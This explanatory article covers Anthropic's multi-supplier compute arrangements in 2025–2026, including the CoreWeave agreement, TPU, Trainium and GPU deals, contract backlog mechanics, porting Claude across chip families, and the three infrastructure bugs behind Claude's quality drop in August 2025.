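# The CoreWeave agreement and Anthropic's use of several computing suppliers, 2025–2026

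## What an AI company buys when it rents computing power

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of large language models and sells access to them. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". CoreWeave, a cloud company in Livingston, New Jersey, rents out computers that customers use over a network. It was founded in 2017 and listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in March 2025.

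On 10 April 2026 CoreWeave announced a multi-year agreement to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for Claude, starting later that year. The capacity would come from various Nvidia chips in American data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). Anthropic already rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and within months it had also signed with SpaceX and several smaller cloud companies. All of them supply compute, the industry's word for the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models.

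### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. A language model consists of many billions of numbers. During training, chips run text through the model, measure how far its predictions were off, and adjust each number slightly to reduce the error. A large model does not fit on one chip, and one chip would take too long to process the text, so thousands of chips divide the work. After every step they exchange their corrections so that all of them continue from the same updated model. These steps repeat for weeks or months, and each takes as long as the slowest chip needs. A training run therefore needs a large block of similar chips with very fast connections between them, usually on one site, for the whole length of the run. If a chip fails, engineers may have to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

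Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. A single request occupies only the chips that hold one copy of the model, which may be one server or a few. The copies don't need to communicate with each other, so a company can keep some in Virginia and others in Oregon, or split them between cloud companies. Matching the number of chips to demand is difficult because traffic rises during working hours and falls at night, and a popular new product can push it up within days. If a company has too few chips, users get slow answers or run into usage limits, and if it has too many, it pays for idle machines. Distance from users also matters a little because it adds to the time they wait for a reply.

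CoreWeave plans its buildings around this difference. Its *2025 Annual Report* describes smaller sites close to customers for inference, where proximity reduces delay, and larger sites for training, where delay matters less. But the same chips can do both jobs, and CoreWeave advertises that customers can switch its capacity between them. Some training also looks a lot like inference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes large numbers of answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training software adjusts the model to favour the better ones. CoreWeave's announcement of the April agreement referred to the "development and deployment" of Claude, which SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave inks multiyear cloud deal with Anthropic* (2026) took to suggest that Anthropic would do both training and inference there.

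A company with many suppliers can divide inference among them more easily than training. Ten blocks of 10,000 chips in ten places can serve users about as well as one block of 100,000, but they are a poor substitute for the single block in a large training run.

### Three families of chips

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Anthropic uses three main kinds and gets them through different commercial arrangements.

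Graphics processing units, or GPUs, come from Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD. Engineers first developed them to draw images on screens, which, like AI, involves doing many simple calculations at once. Nvidia sells its GPUs widely, and CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all buy them and rent them out. A customer who has written software for Nvidia GPUs can therefore move it from one cloud company to another with fairly modest changes.

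The tensor processing unit, or TPU, is an accelerator that Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. Google has traditionally kept TPUs in its own data centres and rented them out through Google Cloud. In April 2026, Google Cloud said Anthropic would get more TPUs both through Google's cloud services and through Broadcom, which supplies Google-built TPUs (Google Cloud, 2026).

Amazon designs Trainium chips, installs them in its own data centres and rents them out through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Despite their name, the chips run inference as well as training.

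A company that prepares its models for Trainium can rent the chips only from Amazon. For TPUs, it can rent from Google or Google's partners. GPUs give it a wider choice of providers, though nearly all of them depend on Nvidia.

### From the power station to the model

The cloud company whose name appears on a contract is usually one link in a longer chain. CoreWeave's own arrangements show the others.

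Rented computing power depends first on electricity. CoreWeave signs advance contracts for electricity, called power purchase agreements, to cover its existing and planned sites. The next requirement is a building with a grid connection and cooling equipment. CoreWeave leases much of its space from data-centre developers, often for far longer than its own customers commit to. It owns 15% of a joint venture for one campus in New Jersey, and a developer owns the other 85%. Once construction ends, CoreWeave will rent the campus from the venture for an initial 15 years, at a rent that depends on the construction cost.

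The next stage is the chips, which Nvidia designs, contract manufacturers make, and server companies assemble into racks. CoreWeave warns its investors that its suppliers rely heavily on semiconductors from Taiwan. The cloud company buys the finished machines, connects them, adds software that assigns work and detects faults, and rents them out. The AI company, at the end of the chain, loads its model and sells the output. A problem at any earlier stage, such as a late electrical transformer or a shortage of memory chips, leaves the AI company short of capacity, even though it has no contract with the firm at fault.

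Some companies fill several roles in the supply chain. Google designs accelerators, owns data centres, runs a cloud business and trains its own Gemini models, which compete with Claude. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, which sell storage, databases and ordinary computing to businesses of every sort. Anthropic's hyperscaler suppliers are Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, are younger cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators.

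The most important difference between the two groups may be where their money comes from. The biggest technology companies pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generate, while neoclouds have to use other people's money (Global Data Center Hub, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, 2026). For most of the current boom that money came from lenders, but customers who pay in advance have become a second source. CoreWeave borrows mainly against its equipment and its customers' contracts, so a customer's promise to pay helps make construction possible. The borrowing is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's net interest expense was $846 million on revenue of $3.66 billion (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, 2026), or about 23 cents per dollar of revenue.

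### Megawatts, chips, dollars and years

Companies describe these contracts by power capacity, number of chips, price and duration, but seldom disclose all four. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is an exception. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, reports that the contract covers more than 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 GPUs, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

The industry measures computing capacity in megawatts of electrical power. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The industry counts this way because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run, and because a supplier can promise power for 2028 before anyone has decided which chips will use it. The figures in the SpaceX contract work out to roughly 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. Megawatts are a poor guide to how much computing a customer gets, because newer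 chips do more work with the same electricity. A chip count means little without the model of chip. Dollar totals depend on the length of the contract, and a headline figure may include optional extensions or spending that the contract lets the customer back out of.

All four units can describe capacity that does not exist yet. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, which it expected to start coming online in 2027. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026) put the amount at about 3.5 gigawatts. That is more than twice the power CoreWeave had running across its whole business in mid-2026.

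CoreWeave publishes figures for its active power, which its data centres can use now, and its contracted power, which also includes what it has secured for later. At the end of 2025 it had a little over 850 megawatts active and about 3.1 gigawatts contracted, so 27% of its contracted power was active. The Energy Mag reported that by the end of June 2026 it had 1.5 gigawatts active and about 3.7 gigawatts contracted, or about 41%.

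Before a customer can use contracted power, the developer must finish the building and connect it to the grid, and the cloud company must install the racks, cables and cooling, test the machines and hand them over. CoreWeave begins to record revenue only at the handover, but its costs begin when it receives the powered building, according to Futurum's *CoreWeave Q1 FY 2026* (2026), an analyst's note. A delay therefore leaves the customer without chips and the supplier with expenses but no income to cover them. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its planned capital spending for the year by about 40%, to between $12 billion and $14 billion, because a single data centre that another company was responsible for had fallen behind schedule. This account comes from Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025), an AI-written summary of the company's call with investors.

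### Minimum commitments and backlog

Cloud customers can pay by the hour for what they use, but AI companies that need thousands of chips generally sign contracts lasting several years. These contracts usually include a minimum commitment, which the customer must pay over the term even if it doesn't use all the capacity. This arrangement is also called "take-or-pay". Contracts with customer commitments brought in 98% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and their initial terms generally run from one to six years.

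Suppose a customer promises to spend at least $10 billion with a cloud company over five years, but its business grows more slowly than it hoped and it uses only $8 billion worth of computing. It still owes the remaining $2 billion and gets nothing further for it.

The supplier counts the same promise as backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. How fast the backlog shrinks depends on the type of contract. For example, the customer might pay for its use as it goes, at $1.6 billion a year, and pay the rest of its commitment at the end. Or it might reserve a fixed block of chips for $2 billion a year and leave a fifth of them idle. Either way, it pays $10 billion in total.

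| Supplier's backlog | Pay for use, shortfall due at the end | Fixed yearly payment for reserved chips |
|---|---|---|
| At signing | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| After year 1 | $8.4 billion | $8.0 billion |
| After year 2 | $6.8 billion | $6.0 billion |
| After year 3 | $5.2 billion | $4.0 billion |
| After year 4 | $3.6 billion | $2.0 billion |
| After year 5, before any shortfall payment | $2.0 billion | $0 |
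| After the shortfall payment | $0 | $0 |

The example leaves out accounting rules that can let a supplier record part of an expected shortfall earlier. CoreWeave spreads the revenue from its committed contracts evenly over the term, so they follow the right-hand column.

Some of CoreWeave's contracts start on a fixed date, and others start when it delivers the capacity. If the data centre opened a year late under a contract that starts on delivery, the backlog would still be $10 billion after the first year, and the supplier would have earned nothing. Backlog rises when a company signs contracts and falls as it fulfils them, so a rising backlog is not evidence that new capacity is opening. CoreWeave's backlog grew from about $15 billion at the start of 2025 to $66.8 billion at the end of that year, and to about $132.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

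Companies also have some latitude in what they count as backlog. Under accounting rules, CoreWeave reports "remaining performance obligations", the contract revenue still to come after an allowance for things like service credits and late delivery. These stood at $60.7 billion at the end of 2025, and CoreWeave expected to earn 43% of that within two years. Its backlog was about $6 billion higher because it includes more than these obligations. According to the company's November 2025 results release on Business Wire, backlog adds other amounts that CoreWeave estimates it will earn under committed contracts. CoreWeave will earn the full amount under either measure only if it delivers and its customers can pay.

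Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, according to its amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity.

People often judge whether a company can afford such promises by comparing them with its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The software developer Willison (2026) explains that the usual method is to multiply the latest month's revenue by 12. Anthropic reportedly multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies its monthly subscription revenue by 12, and adds the two. Willison quotes this description from a Reuters Breakingviews column, which cites an unnamed source. Under this method, a company with $2 billion of usage-based sales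 in 28 days and $300 million a month from subscriptions would have a run-rate of $29.6 billion.

A fast-growing company's run-rate is much higher than the money it has taken in. Anthropic put its run-rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and above $47 billion in May 2026, when its sales over the previous twelve months must have been a fraction of that. Run-rate calculations also rely on customers continuing to buy at the latest pace, though most have no obligation to. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) pointed out that Anthropic has fixed bills to its cloud suppliers, while its own customers can leave whenever they like.

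## 2025: Anthropic adds Google chips, Microsoft's cloud and its own sites to Amazon

Anthropic entered 2025 with two large cloud suppliers, Amazon and Google, and it gave Amazon the bigger role. Both relationships dated from 2023. In September 2023 Anthropic named AWS its primary cloud provider, and Amazon announced a $4 billion investment in the company. In November 2024 Amazon pledged another $4 billion, bringing its total to $8 billion for a minority stake, and Anthropic made AWS its primary training partner as well. Amazon said Anthropic would train and run its future models on Trainium and on Inferentia, another Amazon accelerator. Anthropic also trained models on Google's machines and sold Claude through Vertex AI, Google's AI service for businesses.

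Neither Amazon nor Anthropic specified a percentage for "primary", and Anthropic still used other suppliers. But Anthropic's engineers wrote kernels, the small programs that run directly on an accelerator, for Amazon's chips and advised Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, on future versions of Trainium. Anthropic said it chose Trainium for its "strong price-performance", meaning computing per dollar, and for how far the system could scale.

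Anthropic's need for computing grew quickly in 2025. Its run-rate revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of the year to more than $5 billion by September, according to company figures collected in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Between late October and mid-December, Anthropic announced new capacity with Google, Fluidstack and Microsoft, while Amazon opened the largest cluster Anthropic had yet used.

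### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is a group of Amazon data centres whose Trainium2 chips are connected so that they can work on the same training run. AWS announced it in December 2024 at re:Invent, its annual conference, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*. On 29 October 2025 Amazon declared it fully operational, with nearly 500,000 chips and Anthropic already using them. Amazon said this was more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its earlier models.

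Amazon designed the cluster to handle the heavy data traffic between chips during training. Each server holds 16 chips. Four servers form what Amazon calls an UltraServer, whose 64 chips communicate over dedicated high-speed cables. A second network connects the UltraServers within and between buildings. Amazon described Rainier as having "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, but half a million chips, at 64 per UltraServer, would fill fewer than 8,000.

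Accounts of its location also differ. Amazon described several data centres across the United States, including some in St. Joseph County, Indiana. SiliconANGLE (2025) placed all of the nearly 500,000 chips in seven buildings on one campus, where AWS reportedly planned 23 more buildings and a total of over 2.2 gigawatts. Anthropic had far less capacity than that in 2025.

Amazon also forecast that Claude would run on more than one million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, for both training and inference. It is hard to tell whether Amazon met that deadline. The summary above its October article now gives more than a million as a current figure, but the number is still a forecast in the text below. On an undated AWS page for Trainium customers, James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, refers to "almost a million" chips training and serving Claude, so the count came close to a million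 at some point and may have passed it. The forecast covered all the Trainium2 chips that Claude used, so some of them may have been outside Rainier.

Amazon didn't announce a price or a minimum payment for this capacity. Unlike Anthropic's other projects of that autumn, Rainier already existed. In April 2026, Amazon still described itself as Anthropic's primary training and cloud provider.

### October: up to one million TPUs

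On 23 October 2025, six days before Amazon opened Rainier, Anthropic and Google announced that Anthropic would expand its use of Google's TPU chips. The agreement covered up to one million TPUs and was worth "tens of billions of dollars". The companies expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, mentioned Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, as part of Google's offering.

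The figures for chips and power are roughly consistent. A million chips sharing somewhat more than a gigawatt would have over a kilowatt each, compared with about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU in Anthropic's later contract with SpaceX. But one million was a maximum, and neither company announced a minimum, so a reader in October 2025 could not have worked out how much Anthropic would owe if it took only half that many. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* says the company "plan[s] to expand" its use of Google's technology. Google Cloud (2025) likewise referred to "plans to access" the chips, and added the standard legal warning that actual events might differ.

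Google said Anthropic chose TPUs for their price-performance and efficiency, and because it already had experience with them. Anthropic put more weight on demand. It had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number on pace to spend over $100,000 a year had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months. It also said the extra capacity would support more thorough testing and alignment research, which is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

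The argument from demand is easier to check than the argument from price. Anthropic's revenue was multiplying, and it needed more chips. On price, Anthropic had praised Trainium in the same words a year earlier, and these announcements included no cost figures for either chip. Both claims could be true if each chip is cheaper for different work, but outsiders could not test them.

In the same announcement, Anthropic presented its mix of suppliers as a deliberate strategy. It said it used three "chip platforms" (TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs), even though each needs its own software work. Anthropic said this let it keep improving Claude while "maintaining strong partnerships across the industry", and that it remained committed to Amazon and to Project Rainier. A year later, the company also emphasised security of supply. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on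 compute*, reported from the prospectus that Anthropic's system for assigning work to different chips reduces its dependence on any one supplier.

Anthropic was also buying TPUs from Broadcom, Google's partner in developing the chips, and had placed its first large order before the October announcement. In September 2025 Broadcom told investors about a $10 billion order from a customer it didn't name. In December its chief executive, Hock Tan, identified the customer as Anthropic and the product as racks of Ironwood TPUs, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. By then Anthropic had ordered another $11 billion worth for delivery in late 2026.

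These orders are firmer than a plan to use "up to" a million chips, but it isn't clear whether the racks count towards that million. Adding Broadcom's figures to Google's "tens of billions" could therefore count the same chips twice. A company that orders whole racks, instead of renting TPUs from Google Cloud, also needs a building to put them in.

### November: data centres with Fluidstack

On 12 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on American data centres with Fluidstack, a cloud company based in Britain. The first sites would be in Texas and New York, with others to follow, and they would come online throughout 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025), this was the first major construction project Anthropic had taken on directly instead of relying on a cloud company such as Amazon or Google.

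Anthropic's stated reasons had to do with design, speed and politics:

- The buildings would suit Anthropic's own workloads, which it said would make them more efficient and support its research.
- The two companies said Anthropic had picked Fluidstack for its ability to deliver gigawatts of power, according to ICT Business' *Anthropic Plans to Invest $50 Billion in US Data Centers*.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the expansion essential to faster scientific progress and to American technology, as reported by Ticong (2025), in *Anthropic’s $50B AI Bet Starts in Texas and New York*.
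- Robotics and Automation News (2025) connected the project to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which aims to expand domestic technology capacity. Anthropic forecast about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 in construction.

Anthropic stated the $50 billion as a flat figure rather than a maximum, but it was a spending plan, not a disclosed contract. The company didn't name the exact sites or give their capacity in megawatts. Lockwood, whose website lists large AI data centres, noted that the sites might be new or might overlap with ones already linked to the developers TeraWulf and Cipher. Anthropic (2026) called its agreement for more TPU capacity, announced in April 2026, "a major expansion" of the $50 billion commitment. This suggests that it counts some of its chip contracts together with its construction pledge, so the sum may also overlap with other deals.

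A contract in December gave a clearer view of how such a site works. On 17 December Hut 8 (2025), a Miami company that develops power and data-centre sites, announced a partnership with Anthropic and Fluidstack for "at least 245 megawatts (MW) and up to 2,295 MW". The capacity came in three parts:

- Hut 8 would build 245 megawatts at its River Bend campus in Louisiana. This is the power available to the computers themselves, and the site would draw 330 megawatts from the grid to supply it. Bradbury expected the capacity to come online by early 2027.
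- Fluidstack received a right of first offer on up to 1,000 megawatts more at River Bend, if the site can get the electricity. Hut 8 must offer it this capacity before looking for another tenant, but Fluidstack doesn't have to take it.
- Hut 8 and Anthropic "may" together develop up to 1,050 megawatts at other places.

Only the first part, about 11% of the headline figure, was firm. Fluidstack, not Anthropic, signed the lease for it, which runs for 15 years and is worth $7.0 billion, and Google agreed to back the payments for the whole term, according to a second Hut 8 release of the same day. So a developer owns the site, Fluidstack rents it and operates the computers, and Anthropic uses them. If the Texas and New York sites follow the same pattern, Anthropic does not own the buildings there, and the sites are its "own" only in the sense that their builders designed them for it.

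Anthropic didn't say in November which type of chip the sites would use, but Google's guarantee is a clue. Shih (2025) argued in *Anthropic investing $50b to build capacity in partnership with Fluidstack* that the press had mistaken the plan for a property deal when it was more about cloud services and chips, and that Google was involved. Later reporting supports him. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. They are for data centres reportedly in places including New York, Texas and Louisiana, the three states in the Fluidstack and Hut 8 announcements. This and the racks from Broadcom make it likely that the sites were mainly for TPUs, though Anthropic hadn't said so by the end of 2025.

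If that is right, Anthropic's new suppliers were less independent of one another than they appear. Google Cloud would rent TPUs to Anthropic, Broadcom would sell it TPUs, and Fluidstack would house TPUs in at least one building whose rent Google had guaranteed. This arrangement would reduce Anthropic's dependence on Google's data centres but not on Google's chip design.

### November: Microsoft and Nvidia

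The agreement of 18 November 2025 with Microsoft and Nvidia was different because Anthropic made a firm commitment to spend a large sum, $30 billion, on computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The machines would use two generations of Nvidia hardware, Grace Blackwell and its successor Vera Rubin. The companies didn't announce a start date or how many years the spending would cover.

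Under the rest of the agreement, Anthropic would contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity, Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion. It is unclear whether the gigawatt was in addition to the $30 billion. Microsoft's announcement presented it that way in one sentence, but in another described Anthropic's whole initial commitment as up to one gigawatt of Nvidia systems. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) reported up to a gigawatt from Azure and, separately, "a similar amount" of compute. The safest reading is that Anthropic made a firm commitment to the $30 billion but not to a specific amount of power.

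The investment from Microsoft and Nvidia was also not certain to arrive immediately. Anthropic's funding round of February 2026 included only "a portion" of it, according to AllMind. The full $15 billion would pay for only half of the Azure commitment. Some of Anthropic's spending would also return to its new shareholders, since Anthropic pays Microsoft for the capacity and Microsoft buys the chips from Nvidia.

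The main reason Microsoft and Anthropic gave for the deal was sales. Companies that already used Azure could now get Claude through Microsoft Foundry, a service for building software on AI models, and Microsoft promised to keep Claude available in its Copilot assistants. Claude became the only frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, available on all three of the largest clouds. A business that keeps its data on Azure may prefer to buy AI there too, and Anthropic could reach such a customer only by working with Microsoft, even if it already had enough chips.

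Nvidia's part was closer to what Anthropic already had with Amazon. Anthropic would adapt its models to run faster and more cheaply on Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia would take Anthropic's workloads into account when designing future chips. The companies called this their first deep technology partnership, though Anthropic already used GPUs and had listed them among its three platforms in October. The agreement added a third large cloud and a big, firm order for a type of chip that Anthropic could also rent elsewhere.

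### The suppliers in place on 31 December 2025

CoreWeave, which signed its agreement in April 2026, was at least Anthropic's fifth compute provider, after Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Fluidstack. Calling it the third is a mistake because that omits Microsoft and Fluidstack, both of which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The count of five excludes Broadcom, which sold Anthropic hardware rather than a cloud service.

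The table separates what the companies described as firm or already running from what they called a plan or a maximum. Its amounts come from the announcements made at the time. Anthropic disclosed its minimum payments only in late 2026, after signing further contracts. Sean puts Google's share of those payments at $121.3 billion, Amazon's at $110.0 billion and Microsoft's at $44.9 billion.

| Supplier | Announced | Chips | Firm or already running | Planned or "up to" | Start |
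|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS), supplier since 2023 | Rainier opened 29 October 2025 | Trainium2 | Nearly 500,000 chips at opening; no price given | More than 1 million chips by the end of 2025 | Running |
| Google Cloud, supplier since 2023 | Expansion on 23 October 2025 | TPU | No minimum given for the expansion | Up to 1 million chips; tens of billions of dollars; well over 1 GW | 2026 |
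| Broadcom (hardware only) | Customer named in December 2025 | TPU (Ironwood racks) | Orders of $10 billion and $11 billion, which may overlap with the Google agreement | None given | Second order due in late 2026 |
| Fluidstack, Texas and New York | 12 November 2025 | Not announced; probably TPU | No contract terms given | $50 billion | During 2026 |
| Fluidstack and Hut 8, Louisiana | 17 December 2025 | Not announced; probably TPU | 245 MW, under a $7.0 billion lease signed by Fluidstack | Up to 2,295 MW, including other sites | Early 2027 |
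| Microsoft (Azure) | 18 November 2025 | Nvidia GPU | $30 billion of Azure capacity | Up to 1 GW | Not announced |

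## How Claude runs on different chips, and the faults of August 2025

By the end of 2025 Anthropic ran Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. Users don't choose the chip, and Anthropic wants Claude's answers to be equally good on every kind. But each kind needs its own software, and a mistake in that software can make Claude worse for only some users. In August and early September 2025, Claude had three overlapping faults, two of them on TPUs.

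### Preparing one model for several chips

The numbers that make up a trained model, and the calculations done with them, are much the same on any chip. Most of the work of getting the model to run on a particular chip is turning those calculations into instructions the chip can carry out quickly.

Engineers write the calculations in a general form, such as "multiply these two grids of numbers", and a program called a compiler translates them for the chip. Nvidia's compiler is part of its CUDA software, Google's is called XLA, and Amazon's is part of its Neuron toolkit. A compiler also sets the order of the calculations, which data stays in the chip's fastest memory and which steps are merged. Two compilers can therefore turn the same model into programs that differ a good deal in speed and slightly in their results.

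Automatic translation often produces code that is too slow for the few calculations that take up most of the running time, so engineers write kernels for those by hand, as Anthropic did for Trainium. A GPU has many small processors that work through thousands of tasks side by side, while TPUs and Trainium rely on a few large units built for multiplying grids of numbers. A kernel written for one kind of chip won't run on another, and the best way to arrange the work may also differ. If researchers change the model's design, engineers may have to redo the affected kernels for every kind of chip.

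Chips also differ in the number formats they handle well. Using fewer bits per number saves memory and time but loses precision. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while many other accelerators need at least 8 bits. Bfloat16, a common format in AI, uses 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant digits.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible token a score, and software picks from among the highest. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 0.125, so the chip rounds each score in that range to the nearest one:

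| Candidate token | Exact score | Score in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20.02 | 20.0 |
| B | 20.05 | 20.0 |
| C | 20.07 | 20.125 |

B is a better candidate than A, but rounding gives them the same score, and the software may take whichever comes first in its list. Rounding also widens the gap between B and C. A token's probability rises exponentially with its score, so C should be about 2% more likely than B, but rounding makes it 13% more likely. In a 32-bit format, the steps in this range are about two millionths, so all three scores stay distinct. Programs often mix the two formats to save time, and one part of the program may then rank B above A using 32-bit scores while another part, using the rounded scores, treats them as equal.

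Engineers must also decide how to split the model over several chips. A model of 400 billion numbers at 16 bits each takes up 800 gigabytes. Storing it requires at least nine chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each, or five with 192 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Engineers can give each chip a slice of every calculation, which requires very fast connections because the chips must combine their results many times per token. Or they can give each chip a different section of the model and pass the work from one chip to the next, which needs less communication but can leave chips waiting. The best choice depends on each chip's memory and how the supplier has connected the machines, so a layout that suits a Trainium UltraServer may work poorly on a rack of GPUs.

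Splitting a model differently can slightly change its output even when the program has no mistakes, because it changes the order in which the chips add numbers. In bfloat16, adding 0.05 to 16 gives 16.05, which rounds back to 16, and adding another 0.05 gives 16 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.1, and 16.1 rounds up to 16.125.

### Checking the outputs and routing the requests

These small differences make testing harder. Engineers can't require a TPU and a GPU to produce identical text, because when two tokens are nearly tied, the chips may pick different ones, and the rest of the answer can then differ. Instead, they can compare the scores inside the model and allow a small margin, or run the model on large sets of questions, called evaluations, and compare the results.

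Anthropic says it has "strict equivalence standards" for its versions of Claude on different hardware, in a statement quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The standards are meant to give users the same quality whichever platform serves them. InfoQ points out that Anthropic must therefore validate any infrastructure change on every platform and in every configuration. Three kinds of chip, several model sizes and various settings for each produce many combinations.

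Once a version passes its tests, engineers load it onto a pool of machines with the same chips and settings. A router, software that directs incoming traffic, then sends each request to a pool with machines that hold the right model, have room for another request and can handle the length of the text. Routers often send a user's next message to the same machines because those may still have the earlier part of the conversation in memory.

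### What carries over to another Nvidia supplier

When Anthropic signed with CoreWeave, it already had a version of Claude that ran under CUDA, with suitable kernels and number formats. If a new supplier offers the same model of GPU in similar racks, Anthropic can probably also split Claude across the chips in the same way.

Engineers still have to connect the new site to Anthropic's systems. This includes copying the model there securely, setting up monitoring, adapting to the supplier's storage and network, and configuring the router to use another pool. They also have to repeat the tests, because a different driver (the software through which a computer controls its GPUs) or a badly configured network can cause errors or slow the chips down.

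How much more work engineers must do depends on which GPUs arrive, because Nvidia's generations differ in memory, number formats and how many GPUs share the fastest connections. A kernel written for an older generation will often run on a newer one without using all of its speed, so engineers may still rewrite it. This is less work than moving Claude to a new family of chips.

### The three faults of August 2025

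In August 2025 users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse or less consistent. By late August, developers were sharing examples of broken or contradictory code on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving money on computing. Willison (2025) noted that the timing was unfortunate for Anthropic because OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which he considered a real competitor to Claude for writing code.

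In a technical postmortem published on 17 September, Anthropic blamed three separate bugs and said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The table combines the postmortem's findings, as InfoQ reported them, with dates from Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

| Fault | Chips involved | Models affected | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
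| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Not specific to one chip | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, worse from 29 August |
| Corrupted output | TPUs | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| Corrupted output | TPUs | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler fault in choosing tokens | TPUs | Haiku 3.5, some Sonnet 4 requests and Opus 3 | 26 August to 5 September for Haiku and Sonnet |

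The misrouting sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for the wrong context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic had referred in its log to "a small percentage" of requests, which may be fair as an average over the month but not for that hour.

A fault can also affect a larger share of users than of requests. If the router had assigned each request at random during that hour, someone who sent ten requests to Sonnet 4 would have had an 83% chance of having at least one misrouted. If it kept each user on the same machines, fewer people would have been affected, but they would have had the problem repeatedly. That might explain why some users found Claude badly broken while others noticed nothing.

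The corrupted output came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on the TPU servers behind the Claude API, which developers use to connect their software to Claude. The setting caused an error while the model was generating tokens. The Decoder describes the results as odd characters and broken code.

The compiler fault affected how software narrows down the candidates for the next token. A "top-k" operation picks out the highest scores, for example the best 40 out of many thousands. Finding exactly the right 40 takes time, so chips can use a faster approximate method that may miss a few. Anthropic traced the problem to a hidden bug that made the XLA compiler translate the approximate operation incorrectly for TPUs. The Decoder says the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. InfoQ says the fault lasted almost two weeks for Haiku 3.5, longer than the ten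 days recorded in Anthropic's log.

All three faults were active from 26 August to 2 September and could affect Sonnet 4, so two users who got bad answers from it that week might have encountered different faults. Anthropic said the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which gave it "a confusing mix of reports" with no obvious single cause. In its log update on 9 September, it listed two faults and was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the affected models and said it had found the causes and put a fix in place for each.

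### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic's internal checks didn't catch the faults at first, and its engineers identified them only after many users had complained. Random variation in evaluation scores probably explains part of the delay. Suppose an evaluation has 500 questions and a healthy model gets 80% of them right. Chance typically moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points from one run to the next. A fault that ruins one answer in a hundred lowers the score by at most 0.8 points, which is too little to stand out. On a busy service, the same fault could still spoil thousands of answers a day. An evaluation that runs on healthy machines can't detect a routing fault, however many questions it has.

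Anthropic promised to use more sensitive evaluations and to run them in more places. The Decoder lists continuous monitoring among the promised changes. The company also said it would build better tools for investigating users' complaints without compromising their privacy.

The programmer Mike Hearn disagreed with this emphasis in a comment on the forum Hacker News, which InfoQ quotes. He was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of a program against a known correct answer. He said Anthropic's test for the compiler bug only printed the outputs. His criticism seems reasonable for the compiler bug, because a test could give the top-k operation a list of scores and compare its choice with the right one. But such a test has to include the conditions that trigger the bug, and it would not have caught the misrouting, so Anthropic needs both kinds of test.

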